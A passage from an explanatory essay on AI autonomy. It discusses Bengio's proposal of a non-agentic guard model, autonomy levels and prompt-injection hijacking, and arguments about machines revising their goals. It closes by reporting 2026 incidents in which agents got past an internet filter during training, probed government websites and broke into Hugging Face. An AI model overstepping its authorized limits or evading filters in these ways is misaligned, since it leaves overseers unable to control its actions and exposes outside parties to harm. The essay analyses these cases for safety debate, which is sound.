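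That line applies to the model alone. A programmer could write a harness that queries the Scientist AI for which of a hundred actions is most likely to make money, carries out that action, and repeats the process. The model would still have no goals, but the model and harness together would be an agent. A person who followed every recommendation without thinking would have much the same effect. This is a real risk, given how readily Claude Code's users approved its permission requests. A non-agentic model therefore stays safe only if people control what others connect to it and keep judging its advice.

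Bengio and colleagues expect some companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose using the Scientist AI as a guard. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability exceeds a set limit. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If the limit is 0.1% and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions that each carry that risk, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

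The proposal is a research plan, and its best safety arguments apply to a system that would have to be trained from scratch. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt an existing model as a guard, though they admit this offers weaker assurances.

### How risk grows as people give up control

Risks to people increase as users hand more control to an agent, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They describe five levels:

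1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that programmers have written.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to put into it.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

A false statement at the first level doesn't affect what the system does next. At the third level it may lead the model to choose the wrong tool, and at the fourth the model may base many later steps on it. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about hijacking, in which an outsider's hidden instructions make an agent send out private information.

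Mitchell and colleagues want nobody to build systems at the fifth level, which they describe as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". GPT-6 Astra wrote and ran its own maze solver when ARC Prize gave it a harness for that purpose, but this was hardly the danger they had in mind. Their rule would prohibit ordinary coding agents if it didn't mention constraints, but because it does, it depends on whether those constraints hold.

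They reached their conclusion by reviewing products and research and judging how autonomy affects values such as accuracy and safety. They didn't measure how much harm agents caused at each level of autonomy. Their general claim also doesn't always hold, because a person's control can make results worse, as it did when the bookkeeper reviewed every invoice. Giving up control may mean fewer mistakes but a bigger worst one, since nobody is there to stop it. People who fear disasters and people who want fewer everyday errors can therefore disagree about autonomy even if they agree on the facts.

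Lanier thinks the argument about autonomy is a distraction. In *The Myth Of AI* he imagines cheap drones that kill people. He argues that the drones are the problem whether teenagers or an AI program sends them, so society should control the devices that can do harm. This makes sense for drones, but some agents can gain access to things that people tried to keep from them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. With such agents, controlling what they can reach also requires controlling how they behave.

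### Machines that revise their goals

Most writers on the long-term risks of AI have assumed that a rational machine would never change its final goal. A machine whose only goal is to cure diseases has a reason not to switch to collecting stamps, because it would then cure fewer diseases. Totschnig thinks this view rests on questionable assumptions about goals, and argues that a general intelligence might change its goal as it came to understand the world better. For example, the machine may begin to wonder whether deafness is a disease, or whether a longer life is always a better one. Once it has settled such questions, it may be pursuing a goal its makers never had in mind.

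*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply by the computer scientist Louise Dennis, examines the difference between goals in this rich sense and the fixed quantities that many AI systems maximize. A machine built to increase the number of recorded cures may change its methods as it learns more about disease, but it will still try to increase that number. Totschnig's argument applies better to a machine that receives its goal in words and has to interpret them, as today's language models do, although these models are also trained with numerical rewards.

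Even if Totschnig is right that a machine could choose its own final goals, it doesn't follow that people should let it. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, cite his work to warn that a machine might replace the goal people gave it with one that harms humanity. They call an AI fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They oppose lifting a ban on such AI after a set number of years, because they think some of their reasons for the ban will never expire. One is that machines learn prejudice and deception from human data, and people have had these faults in every generation.

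People with these faults choose their own goals too, but no person can act in a million places at once. Adewumi and colleagues also believe that weapons which merely adapt to their surroundings could threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversaw them, so they don't think a machine has to choose its own goals to be extremely dangerous.

It can be useful for a machine to question its goals. If a hospital told an agent to shorten its waiting list, an agent that never questioned this goal could do it by deleting patients from the list. A good manager would object that the hospital surely wanted to treat them. The agent could raise the same objection and leave the decision to the hospital. It would need the ability to judge a goal, which is part of intelligence under some definitions, but not the power to replace the goal.

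### Building a mind in order to understand it

Some researchers want to learn how minds work by building a machine with its own goals. Minai thinks AI researchers should study intelligence as it occurs in animals. He thinks animals' ability to act for themselves comes from drives such as hunger, curiosity and self-preservation. A machine that receives every purpose in a prompt can't show how a creature comes to have purposes. This is the best argument for letting a machine form its own goals, because researchers couldn't learn the same thing from a supervised assistant.

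Researchers can run the experiment by giving simple drives to simulated creatures in a closed computer world and watching what the creatures come to pursue, without needing a powerful machine with access to bank accounts. The researchers might learn less than they would from a complete artificial mind, but they could stop the experiment at any time.

Minai believes that nobody can fully control a useful AGI, and that we should settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as we do with well-behaved people and trained animals. But this standard would allow many more unacceptable actions from a machine with many copies than from one person or animal. If the copies take a million actions a day and 99.9% are acceptable, 1,000 a day will be unacceptable.

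Segerdahl (2022), a philosopher who discussed Totschnig's article on a research ethics blog, asks whether giving machines the right human self-image is a meaningful goal. He thinks people in this debate often assume that an AI equal to humans must be fully autonomous, because they see themselves that way. An engineer who wants a cure for malaria has no obvious reason to want a machine with a human self-image.

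### What agents do to the people who use them

Lanier, in *Agents of Alienation*, objected to agents for a different reason. He wrote in the 1990s, when Microsoft was selling a cartoonish assistant called Bob and other companies promised programs that would learn their users' tastes and choose their news. He thought an agent and an ordinary filter could be the same program, differing only in how the user thought of it. He argued that people who believe a program is smart defer to it, come to think of it as a person, and limit themselves to what it can represent. For example, someone who once read about Balinese ritual becomes "interested in travel" and sees more and more travel news.

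His remedy was to let people see and edit the program's assumptions about them. He thought a program that allowed this would no longer be an agent. But a program that people can edit can still work unsupervised for long periods. For example, a user can correct its rules in the morning and leave it to work alone all afternoon.

Lanier's claim that agents exist only in the imagination fitted Bob better than it fits an agent that rewrites a program overnight, because the new program exists whatever its owner believes about the agent. Lanier conceded that his objections would be moot if agents really were autonomous, and perhaps conscious. He may have conceded too much, because an agent that really works alone can still narrow its user's tastes. He also predicted that advertisers would learn to manipulate agents instead of people. The experiments in which AI shopping agents reacted much more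 strongly than human shoppers to prices and ratings suggest he was right to worry.

### What OpenAI held back in 2026

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what people had authorized it to do.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had said it would stop training, testing and running its most capable models wherever they could use tools. According to the Press Trust of India, this followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

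The pause applied to work with tools. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had kept the models' intelligence but removed their ability to act, which temporarily made them more like Karnofsky's tools. So even a leading company under heavy competition can hold agents back. But the restraint on new releases didn't last long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its own figures show that agents were doing research at the company in October, though not necessarily with the most capable models. This fits Gwern's expectation that fear of disasters slows the move to agents without ending it.

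These events are good evidence that some of the most capable systems of 2026 could not be trusted to stay within the limits people set, which is a strong reason to supervise them and restrict their tools. An agent that gets past a filter may just be looking for an easier way to finish its task, so the events aren't good evidence that the systems had chosen their own final goals. The release of a newer model doesn't show that OpenAI has solved the problem, since a company may release a model because it has added stronger restrictions around it.

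Whether future general AI should be autonomous remains an open question. If a later model stayed within its authorized scope through years of difficult tests, much of the safety case for supervising it would weaken, although Brynjolfsson's worry about workers would not. Passing those tests would not justify letting the model choose its own final goals, because the tests would only show how well it respects limits that people set.
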